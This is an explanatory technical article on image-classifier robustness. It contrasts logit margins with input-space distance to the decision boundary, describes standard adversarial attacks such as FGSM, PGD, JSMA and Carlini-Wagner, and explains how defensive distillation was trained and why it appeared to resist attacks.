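# Logit margins, distance to the decision boundary, and the failure of defensive distillation

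## Logits, confidence and distance to the decision boundary

An image classifier assigns an image one class from a fixed list. Most are now neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that makes the network return a different class. A single run of the network gives the logit margin, but nobody can compute the input margin of a large network exactly, so the logit margin is a convenient but unreliable substitute. Defensive distillation, a 2015 defence against manipulated images, made the scores many times larger but barely changed the input margin.

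A convenient example is MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of single handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) trained a small network on MNIST in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The network has four convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns, two further layers of 200 units, and one output for each of the ten digits. It classifies 99.5% of the test images correctly.

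### Logits, softmax and temperature

The ten raw outputs are the logits, which can be any real numbers. Suppose the network receives an image of a 7 and produces a logit of 14 for the class 7, 4.5 for the class 9 and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The predicted class is 7 and the logit margin is 14 − 4.5 = 9.5.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

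Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and T, the temperature, is a positive number that is 1 by default. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the ten probabilities add up to one. At T = 1 the example gives the 7 a probability of 0.99992 and the 9 a probability of 0.00007. At T = 10 the same logits give 0.30 and 0.12. At T = 100 they give 0.113 and 0.103, close to the 0.1 that each class would get if all ten logits were equal. The probabilities become more even as T increases, but their order stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that changing the temperature therefore doesn't affect the predicted class or the accuracy.

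Confidence is the softmax probability of the predicted class. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all ten of them doesn't change it. The ratio between the two highest probabilities is exp(logit margin / T), which is about 13,400 to one for the image of the 7 at T = 1. When confidence is high, the logit margin roughly determines it for a given T.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example the loss is 0.00008, but it would have been 9.5 if the correct label had been 9. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training images. No finite logits bring the loss to zero, so widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others always lowers it further. Guo and colleagues observe that once a network classifies almost all its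 training images correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence, and they connect this with the overconfidence they found in large networks. They call a network calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 are right. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average. Dividing its logits by one well-chosen temperature reduced the difference to 1.3 points.

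Even a calibrated confidence score gives only the share of correct answers among images that come from the usual source and receive that score. It doesn't measure how the prediction for a particular image would change if someone altered its pixels.

### The decision boundary and the two margins

Each image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and the network divides that space into ten regions, one per digit. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits are equal. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines a boundary for each pair of classes i and j, as the set of inputs x with zᵢ(x) = zⱼ(x). Only the part of that set where no other class has a higher logit separates the regions of the two classes.

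For an image x with predicted class a, the two margins are as follows, in a form close to the one that Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, use:

logit margin: m(x) = zₐ(x) − max zⱼ(x), taking the maximum over all classes j other than a

input margin: d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a class other than a

Here δ is the change to the image, one number per pixel, and ‖δ‖ is its size. Both margins shrink to zero at the decision boundary, but m(x) is a difference between two outputs of the network, while d(x) is a distance in the space of images.

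An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. If the network classifies an image correctly and the input margin is small, an adversarial example lies close by. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, such as turning the 7 into a 6. The input margin is therefore the distance to the nearest of the nine possible target classes. In most of this work, the attacker knows the network's weights. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) grant in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that real attackers seldom have such access, but consider the assumption important for measuring the worst case.

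The size of δ depends on the norm, the rule for turning 784 pixel changes into one number. Three norms are common:

- L0 counts the pixels that change, by whatever amount.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

Switching one pixel from 0 to 1 has size 1 in the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 has size 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller in L0 and L2 but ten times larger in L∞. An input margin is meaningless unless the norm is specified, and a network can have a large margin in one norm and a small one in another. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

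The decision boundary is usually close to an image in more than one direction. Paiton and colleagues took 100 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, and searched around each for mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. In a network with ordinary training, they found about fifty such directions before the changes needed to reach the boundary became visible.

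### Attacks as upper bounds on the distance

For a deep network, computing d(x) exactly is infeasible. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive input on unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, with a different piece for each pattern of active and inactive units, so an exact method may have to work through a vast number of patterns. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a program for verifying these networks, showed that verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), verifiers still either approximate the answer or use more computation to get a complete one.

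In practice, people estimate the input margin by attacking the network. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.2, the input margin is at most 0.2. It may be much less, because a better search might find a closer example. If the attack finds nothing, it establishes no bound, since the boundary may be far away or the search may have been poor.

Most attacks follow the gradient, so they need one that gives a useful direction. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute how the loss changes with each weight, can also compute how an objective changes with each pixel. The attacker picks an objective, such as the cross-entropy of the correct class (to increase) or of a target class (to decrease), and computes its gradient with respect to the 784 pixels. The attacker then moves the pixels slightly in the direction that improves the objective, clips them to the range from 0 to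 1, and repeats the process until the predicted class changes or the attack reaches its step limit.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why tiny changes to an input can be enough to change its classification. Suppose a linear classifier computes the gap between the scores for 7 and 9 as a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of average size 0.1. Moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that reduces the gap shifts it by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784, or about 7.8, which is most of a logit margin of 9.5. Random noise of the same size has hardly any effect on average because its contributions cancel, so a classifier that withstands noise can still have a small input margin.

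Their fast gradient sign method applies this reasoning to neural networks in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The attack changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so confidence can also be high on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

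Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves the image back to the nearest point within the allowed distance of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from a random point near the original image. On MNIST, they ran 40 steps of size 0.01 within an L∞ distance of 0.3.

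The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels, which suits the L0 norm. It computes how each pixel affects the score of every class, picks the pair of pixels that most raises the target class's score while lowering the others, sets both to full intensity, and repeats. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) got the classifier to output the chosen wrong digit in 97% of attempts, changing on average 4% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

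Carlini and Wagner's measurements on their MNIST network show how loose such bounds can be. They ran their own attacks and earlier ones on the same 1,000 test images. Their attacks search directly for the smallest change that succeeds. The earlier L2 attack was DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. The table gives average distances, where "easiest" is the wrong class that needed the least change and "hardest" is the one that needed the most.

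| Norm | Carlini and Wagner's attack, easiest class | Earlier attack, easiest class | Carlini and Wagner's attack, hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 8.5 pixels | 17 to 20 pixels (two versions of JSMA) | 33 pixels |
| L2 | 1.36 | 2.11 (DeepFool) | 2.60 |
| L∞ | 0.13 | 0.22 (fast gradient sign) | 0.23 |

Relying on JSMA would have given an average L0 margin for the network twice as large as the one the better search found. A weak search also makes a network look more robust than it is when the experimenter fixes the distance and counts the images still classified correctly. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples to make it more robust. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, it classified 95.6% of test images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, but only 89.3% under projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 20 random starts. Stronger searches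 take more computing time. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial examples to bound the distance to the boundary, and finds them with the fast gradient sign method for speed.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues computed the true distance to the nearest adversarial example for a very small network, a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They used the Reluplex program to check whether any adversarial example existed within a given distance, halving the search interval each time. They tried 90 combinations of image and target class in the L∞ norm, and the program finished on 38. On those, the examples found by Carlini and Wagner's attack were at an average distance of 0.042, close to the average true minimum of 0.038. In many individual cases, though, the nearest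 adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's best, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves although better ones exist elsewhere. This network was undefended and its gradients worked normally. When gradients are useless, the attack can overestimate the distance by much more.

A practitioner who runs the digit classifier on a new image has usually made none of these measurements. Suppose the program reports a 7 with 99.99% confidence. With ten classes at T = 1, the logit margin is then between 9.2 and 11.4, depending on how the other nine classes share the remaining 0.01%. How far is this image, in pixels changed or in change per pixel, from one that the network gets wrong?

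## Why a logit margin cannot be read as a distance

A developer can raise or lower both the confidence and the logit margin without moving the decision boundary, so neither one measures an input's distance from that boundary.

### Multiplying the logits by a constant

We can multiply all the logits of any classifier by the same positive number c. In a neural network, we do this by multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by c.

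If zₐ(x) is larger than zⱼ(x), then c·zₐ(x) is larger than c·zⱼ(x). Every input therefore keeps its class, and the decision boundary stays where it was. The input margin d(x) depends only on which inputs get which class, so it stays the same for every image and in every norm. The logit margin, however, becomes c·m(x). With K classes, the confidence is at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−c · m(x)))

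This tends to 1 as c grows, for any image that isn't exactly on the boundary. Suppose the digit classifier's two highest logits for an ambiguous scrawl differ by only 0.1. Setting c = 115 raises its confidence to at least 99.99% but leaves the scrawl the same distance from the boundary.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying a classifier's logits by a constant c > 0 gives an equivalent classifier, because its decisions stay the same. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, solve for the c that brings the confidence as close to 1 as desired. Multiplying the logits by c has the same effect on the softmax as dividing the temperature by c.

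An image classified with 99.99% confidence can therefore have any input margin. The input margin depends on how large the logit margin is compared with how far the logits move when the pixels change. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a change to the image can alter the predicted class only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the L2 size of the resulting change in the logits. For the 7, with its margin of 9.5, the logits have to move by at least 6.7, and the pixel change needed for that depends on the network.

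### The exact distance for a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, each logit changes at a constant rate with each pixel, so the distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula. Each logit is zᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where wᵢ holds one weight per pixel. Let a be the predicted class, j another class, g = zₐ(x) − zⱼ(x) the gap between their logits, and v = wₐ − wⱼ the difference between their weights. A change δ to the image changes the gap by v · δ, so the two classes tie when v · δ = −g.

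Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can achieve: |v · δ| is at most ‖v‖* · ‖δ‖, where ‖v‖* is the dual norm of v. Some δ always attains this limit, so the smallest change that produces a tie has size

distance to the boundary with class j = g / ‖v‖*

The dual norm depends on how the attacker's change is measured:

- For L2, the dual norm is also L2, and the smallest change runs straight along −v.
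- For L∞, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of v. The smallest change shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight.
- For L1, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute value in v. Changing the one pixel with the largest weight is enough.

The formula leaves out the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, and these limits can make the nearest valid image further away. L0 isn't a true norm and has no dual norm.

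The linear classifier that separated 7 from 9 in the previous section had 784 weights of average size 0.1, so their absolute values add up to 78.4. A gap of 9.5 then gives an L∞ distance of 9.5 / 78.4 = 0.12. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1, their L2 norm is 2.8 and the L2 distance is 3.4.

With more than two classes, the input margin is the smallest of these distances over all competitors. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that the nearest boundary needn't belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose that the 7's logit exceeds the 9's by 9.5 and the 1's by 14, and that the corresponding weight differences have L2 norms of 5 and 10. The boundary with the 9 is then 9.5/5 = 1.9 away, and the boundary with the 1 is 14/10 = 1.4 away. The logit margin is the gap to the 9, even though the boundary with the 1 is nearer.

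Three two-class examples separate the gap from the distance:

| Classifier | Gap | L2 norm of the weight difference | Confidence | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 98.2% | 2 |
| First, all logits multiplied by 100 | 400 | 200 | Indistinguishable from 100% | 2 |
| Second | 20 | 40 | 99.9999998% | 0.5 |

Multiplying the first classifier's logits by 100 multiplies both its logit gap and its weight difference by 100, so the distance to the decision boundary stays the same. The second classifier's gap is five times the first one's original gap, but an attacker can flip its answer with a quarter of the change the first one requires.

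### The first-order estimate for a deep network

A deep network has no fixed weight difference, but backpropagation gives its local equivalent, the gradient of the gap with respect to the pixels. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, replace the network near x by its tangent, which is a linear classifier, and apply the same formula:

estimated distance = min over j ≠ a of (zₐ(x) − zⱼ(x)) / ‖∇ₓzₐ(x) − ∇ₓzⱼ(x)‖*

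If the class with the second-highest logit gives the minimum, the estimate equals the logit margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient with respect to the input. Computing the estimate requires a gradient for each competing class. Elsayed and colleagues trained a network to enlarge this ratio on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and saved computation by using only the competing class with the highest logit.

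The ratio is scale-invariant because multiplying the logits by c multiplies both the gap and its gradient by c. It loses this invariance if it is computed from softmax probabilities instead. For a linear classifier with two classes, using probabilities turns the numerator g into sinh(g), which is roughly exp(g)/2 for large g. The estimated distance for the first classifier in the table would then be 13.6 instead of 2, and multiplying its logits by 100 would make the estimate enormous.

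Even with logits, the estimate is exact only if the gap keeps shrinking at its initial rate all the way to the boundary. Suppose the gap is 4 and at first shrinks by 2 per unit of change, which gives an estimate of 2. If the rate drops to 0.2 after the first unit, the boundary along that line is 11 units away. If it rises to 20, the boundary is 1.1 units away. In a ReLU network, the rate is constant within each linear piece and jumps where a neuron switches on or off. The boundary's shape also matters. According to *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), crossing a boundary that curves towards the image takes a smaller change along a given direction than crossing a flat one.

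Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured the error of the first-order distance estimate on a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes. The network used smooth units instead of ReLUs, and its inputs were 200 numbers summarising each CIFAR-10 image. They searched for the nearest boundary point with several numerical optimisers, which usually agreed, and compared its distance with the estimate. The estimate was too low by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images further away.

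The gradient was more useful for finding the direction to the boundary than for estimating the distance. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed it until they crossed the boundary, they had travelled on average 1.06 times the distance to the nearest boundary point they had found. For 7% of the images, though, the line left the range of valid images first. They worked with softmax outputs and a single small network, so their error factors may not carry over to the logits of other networks. The first-order estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance. Guaranteeing a safe distance requires dividing the gap by a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on the gap's slope, as *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes.

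### A common scale and differing slopes

The table shows two different problems. The first is the factor of 100, which scales the first classifier's logit margin on every input. This makes logit margins from different networks incomparable but preserves their order within one network. Dividing by the factor removes it. If the factor is unknown, dividing each network's logit margins by their average over a test set also removes it.

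Differing slopes are harder to correct. Suppose that the last two distances in the table belong to two images in the same deep network. At the first image the gap is 400 and shrinks by 200 per unit; at the second it is 20 and shrinks by 40 per unit. The distances are 2 and 0.5, so the image with the larger gap is also further from the boundary. But if the first image has a gap of 4 and a slope of 2, its distance is still 2, and the image with the smaller gap is four times further from the boundary. No single constant can correct both gaps. As Ngnawé and colleagues point out, capping the slope doesn't ensure the right order either. Here the slopes are 2 and 40, and both satisfy a cap of 40.

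The slopes differ because of the layers before the last one. The last layer is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. Ngnawé and colleagues apply the linear formula to this layer and find that the logit margin is exactly proportional to the distance to the decision boundary in feature space if the weight vectors of every pair of classes are equally far apart. But the earlier layers may turn the same tiny pixel change into a large change in the features near one image and a small change near another.

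Distances between features also depend on an arbitrary scale. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's outputs and halving the next layer's weights changes no decisions but doubles the distances measured at that layer. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) therefore normalises such distances before comparing networks. Pixel distances don't need this correction as long as the images use the same range of values.

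### Why training enlarges the logits

Ordinary training can produce large logits without deliberate scaling, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others widens. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by 2 lowers the loss on all of them without changing any decision. With two classes, the loss at gap g is log(1 + exp(−g)), so doubling a gap of 4 cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003. But if an example is misclassified with a gap of −4, doubling the logits raises its loss from 4.02 to 8.00. Persistent mistakes therefore limit how large the logits grow, as does a penalty on large weights.

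Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove how this growth proceeds in a linear classifier. They assume that some weight vector classifies all the training data correctly, that the classifier has no offset, and that gradient descent uses a fixed, sufficiently small step. The loss must be smooth and have an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does. After t steps, the weights are

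w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a gap of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The gaps therefore grow without limit, in proportion to log t, and roughly double between a thousand steps and a million.

The distance from the nearest training example to the boundary converges to 1/‖ŵ‖, because dividing a gap by the length of w(t) cancels the factor log t. This limit is the largest minimum L2 distance that any such linear classifier can achieve on the training data. The weights approach the direction that achieves it because examples with small gaps have exponentially larger losses and so dominate the gradient. In this special case, training increases the logits and also improves the distances, but the distances improve only because the direction changes. The improvement is slow, with the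 shortfall from the best distance shrinking as 1/log t while the loss falls as 1/t.

The theorem extends to more than two classes with cross-entropy loss. For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues prove it only when gradient descent trains a single layer, the loss goes to zero and the ReLU units eventually stop switching on and off. The result also depends on the training algorithm. In their test, Adam reached zero training error but didn't converge to the same direction as plain gradient descent.

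They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without any penalty on large weights. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the larger logits raised the network's confidence in its remaining mistakes and so increased the loss on them. The experiment shows that logits grew in a real network, but it didn't measure distances to the boundary.

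### Networks with equal outputs and unequal distances

With one hidden layer of ReLU units, a large margin relative to the weights no longer implies a large distance. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with two networks that give the same outputs on all their training data. Each network has a single output whose sign determines the class, so the output's absolute value corresponds to the logit margin.

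The inputs have d = 784 dimensions, as in MNIST. The training set has 784 examples, one along each axis at distance √784 = 28 from the origin, and half of them belong to each class. Both networks have one hidden unit per example, whose weight vector points towards that example. Both output +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one.

In the first network, each unit has an offset that keeps it switched off until the input has moved well towards its own example. A small change to an example affects only one unit, so no change smaller than √d / 2 = 14 can flip the answer. The second network has weights half as large and no offsets. At each training example, the other 783 units are exactly at the threshold for switching on. An attacker can move a positive example slightly towards all 392 negative examples. Each of their units then lowers the output by only about 0.005, but together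 they lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. This change has size 2√2, or about 2.8, and a change half that size reaches the boundary.

The first-order estimate of the distance is correct for the first network, at 14, but much too large for the second. Software usually treats a ReLU unit at exactly zero as switched off, so the second network's gradient includes only one unit, and the estimated distance is 28 when the true distance is at most 1.4.

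The second network is better by the max-margin criterion because it achieves the same outputs with smaller weights. Vardi and colleagues prove that training is biased towards such networks. They consider two-class networks with one hidden layer, trained with the logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems establish that once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, its weights grow without limit and their direction approaches a stationary point of the max-margin problem, a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the size of the output but not its sign, so only the direction affects robustness.

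The negative theorem assumes that all inputs have length √d, that both classes make up a fixed share of the data, and that the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another and not too numerous. Under these assumptions, every stationary point is non-robust, because adding a single vector to the negative examples and subtracting it from the positive ones changes the predicted class of every example. If the number of examples is proportional to d and their inner products stay bounded, the length of this vector also stays bounded as d grows. A companion theorem shows that a sufficiently wide network can classify the same data correctly with the examples at distances proportional to √d from the decision boundary.

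The theorems concern training examples and L2 changes, and don't cover deeper networks. An extension allows larger datasets with clusters if the examples with the smallest output satisfy the conditions. In experiments with random inputs of 100 to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues trained on far more examples than the main theorem permits. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest, and a single vector much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all those examples.

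### High confidence far from the training data

Logit gaps also grow when the input moves far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for piecewise linear networks, assuming that no two classes have identical weights within any linear piece. For almost every input x, the confidence at the rescaled input αx then tends to 1 as α grows.

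The proof follows the points αx as α grows. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so beyond some α these points all lie in the same piece, where each logit is a linear function of α. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds all the others, by a margin that grows without limit. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only rescales this margin, so it still grows without limit.

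Such an input may also be far from the decision boundary, because the logit margin and the distance usually both grow along the line. In that case the large margin does correspond to a large distance, but it doesn't show that the input resembles anything the network has learned to classify.

Pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying uniform random noise by increasing factors. A median factor of 1.5 was enough for 99.9% confidence in their ordinary MNIST network, and 8.1 was enough in their CIFAR-10 network. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the MNIST network still classified 98.7% of the noise images as some digit with more than 95% confidence.

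## How defensive distillation is trained and why it looked robust

Defensive distillation trains a classifier twice, using the first network's probabilities as labels for the second. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, when the known defences either required a new network design or stopped only some attacks. It met their goals of keeping the existing design, preserving accuracy, adding little computation to training and not slowing the network down in use. In their tests on MNIST, it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%.

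### The training procedure

Distillation began as a way to compress neural networks. A very large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, often classifies better than a small network but takes too much computation to run for many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore train a small network (the student) to reproduce the probabilities of the large one (the teacher).

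These probabilities contain information that the ordinary labels lack. A teacher may give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The student could learn from this which 2s look like 3s, but such tiny numbers hardly affect the cross-entropy. Hinton and colleagues raise the teacher's temperature until the probabilities are soft enough to matter, train the student at the same temperature, and then run the student at T = 1. On MNIST, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training. When it was also trained to match a larger network's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74 errors, close to the larger network's 67.

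Papernot and colleagues wanted robustness, not a smaller network, so they gave the teacher and the student the same architecture. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at T, and record its probabilities for all the classes. These are the soft labels.
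3. Train the student on the same images with the soft labels, again at T.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and use it to classify new images.

In step 3, the loss for an image with soft labels tᵢ is

loss = −Σᵢ tᵢ · log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the student's probability for class i at temperature T. With an ordinary label, one tᵢ is 1 and the others are 0, and the formula reduces to the usual cross-entropy.

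Suppose the teacher gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are also 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. To produce that ratio at temperature T, the student needs a logit gap of T · log 1.5, which is 8.1 at T = 20 and 40.5 at T = 100. Step 4 lowers the temperature to 1 without changing the gap, so the ratio becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, for the student trained at T = 20 and 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, for the one trained at T = 100. Both students then classify the image as a 7 with at least 99.97% confidence, even though they were trained to give it a probability of 0.6.

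Papernot and colleagues argued that raising confidence across much of the input space "should lead to strictly better models". They averaged the confidence of their CIFAR-10 network over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero. The average rose from 71.85% with distillation at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. The network trained at T = 20 classified 81.39% of the images correctly, so its average confidence on those images was about 99.6%.

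### The argument for robustness

Papernot and colleagues defined a network's robustness as the average size of the smallest change that alters its answer:

robustness = average of d(x) over inputs x from the usual source

This is the mean input margin, measured in whatever norm suits the application, so an increase would be a real improvement. In a conference talk with the same title as the paper, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) gave two reasons to expect an increase, under the headings "Constraining Training" and "Reducing Jacobian Amplitudes".

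With ordinary labels, training pushes the probability of every wrong class towards zero, even when the image resembles that class. An 8 with some of the strokes of a 3, for example, gets the same label as a clean 8. Papernot and colleagues thought this forces the network into overconfident predictions. They expected soft labels, which give every class its own target, to constrain training, stopping the network from fitting individual images too tightly and helping it with inputs outside the training set.

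They supported this expectation with a theorem from learning theory. It applies to training methods that fit the training data well and are stable, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the loss on any input. For such a method, the average loss on new data approaches the lowest achievable value as the training set grows. Papernot and colleagues argued that distillation is stable because, at a suitable temperature, replacing one example barely changes the soft labels. They conceded that they hadn't strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one. The theorem also covers only the average loss on inputs from the same source as the training data, whereas an attacker chooses inputs that this source may never produce.

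Another difficulty is that the loss in step 3 rewards the student for copying the teacher. It equals the entropy of the soft labels, which the student can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A perfectly trained student would therefore give the same probabilities as the teacher on every training image. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this, but replied that real training finds only approximate solutions from a finite number of examples, and that they saw the student behave better in practice. By their account, the student's advantage over the teacher comes from imperfect training, which makes the advantage hard to predict.

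The argument about sensitivity uses the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each class's probability changes with each pixel. Attackers use such rates to decide which pixels to change. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that if the rates are small, an attacker has to change the image more. Differentiating the softmax gives, in a slightly rearranged form of their equation,

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (pᵢ / T) · Σₗ pₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

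where xⱼ is one pixel and the sum runs over all classes l. The temperature divides the whole expression and also makes the probabilities more even. Take two classes with a logit gap of 1, and a pixel that changes the gap at a rate of 2. The probability of the leading class then changes at a rate of 0.39 at T = 1, 0.05 at T = 10 and 0.005 at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues concluded that for fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces every entry of the Jacobian, which is correct once T is large compared with the gaps between the logits.

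But the deployed network runs at T = 1, where the formula gives no such reduction. Papernot and colleagues argued that the low sensitivity that training at high temperature imposes is "encoded in the weights" and survives the return to T = 1, because changing the temperature doesn't change the weights. They presented this as an intuition that matched their experiments, and said "further formal analysis is needed". The intuition depends on the logits staying fixed, but training at a high temperature changes them.

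### The attack experiments

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on two nine-layer convolutional networks. The MNIST network has the architecture that Carlini and Wagner later reused for their measurements, and the CIFAR-10 network is a wider version of it. Without distillation, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of its test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 80.95% correctly.

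The attack was JSMA, which changes a few features by a large amount. A feature is one pixel in MNIST and one of a pixel's three colour values in CIFAR-10. For each network, Papernot and colleagues picked 100 test images at random and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 targeted attempts. JSMA stopped an attempt if it hadn't reached the target class after changing 112 features.

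The limit of 112 came from an experiment in the paper that introduced JSMA, in which Papernot and colleagues showed altered MNIST digits to 184 people online. The viewers named about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), but only 71% when it had changed more. These results give a reason for the limit on MNIST, but they don't show how much a photograph can change before people stop recognising it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so the same limit allows an attacker to change only 3.6% of them.

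The table shows the share of the 900 attempts that reached the target class. Every distilled network ran at T = 1 during the attack, whatever its training temperature.

| Training temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
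| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

On MNIST, almost all of the fall in the success rate occurs by T = 20. Above that, the rates correspond to 4 to 13 successes out of 900 at each temperature, too few to rank the temperatures. On CIFAR-10, the success rate keeps falling up to T = 100. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the curves flatten once the softmax probabilities are almost even, because a higher temperature can't make them much more even. In their CIFAR-10 network, the highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. If all ten probabilities were equal, each would be 0.1.

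The defence had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, the MNIST network classified 99.05% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.51% without distillation, and the CIFAR-10 network improved slightly, from 80.95% to 81.39%. The largest drop at any temperature was less than 1.4 percentage points on either dataset.

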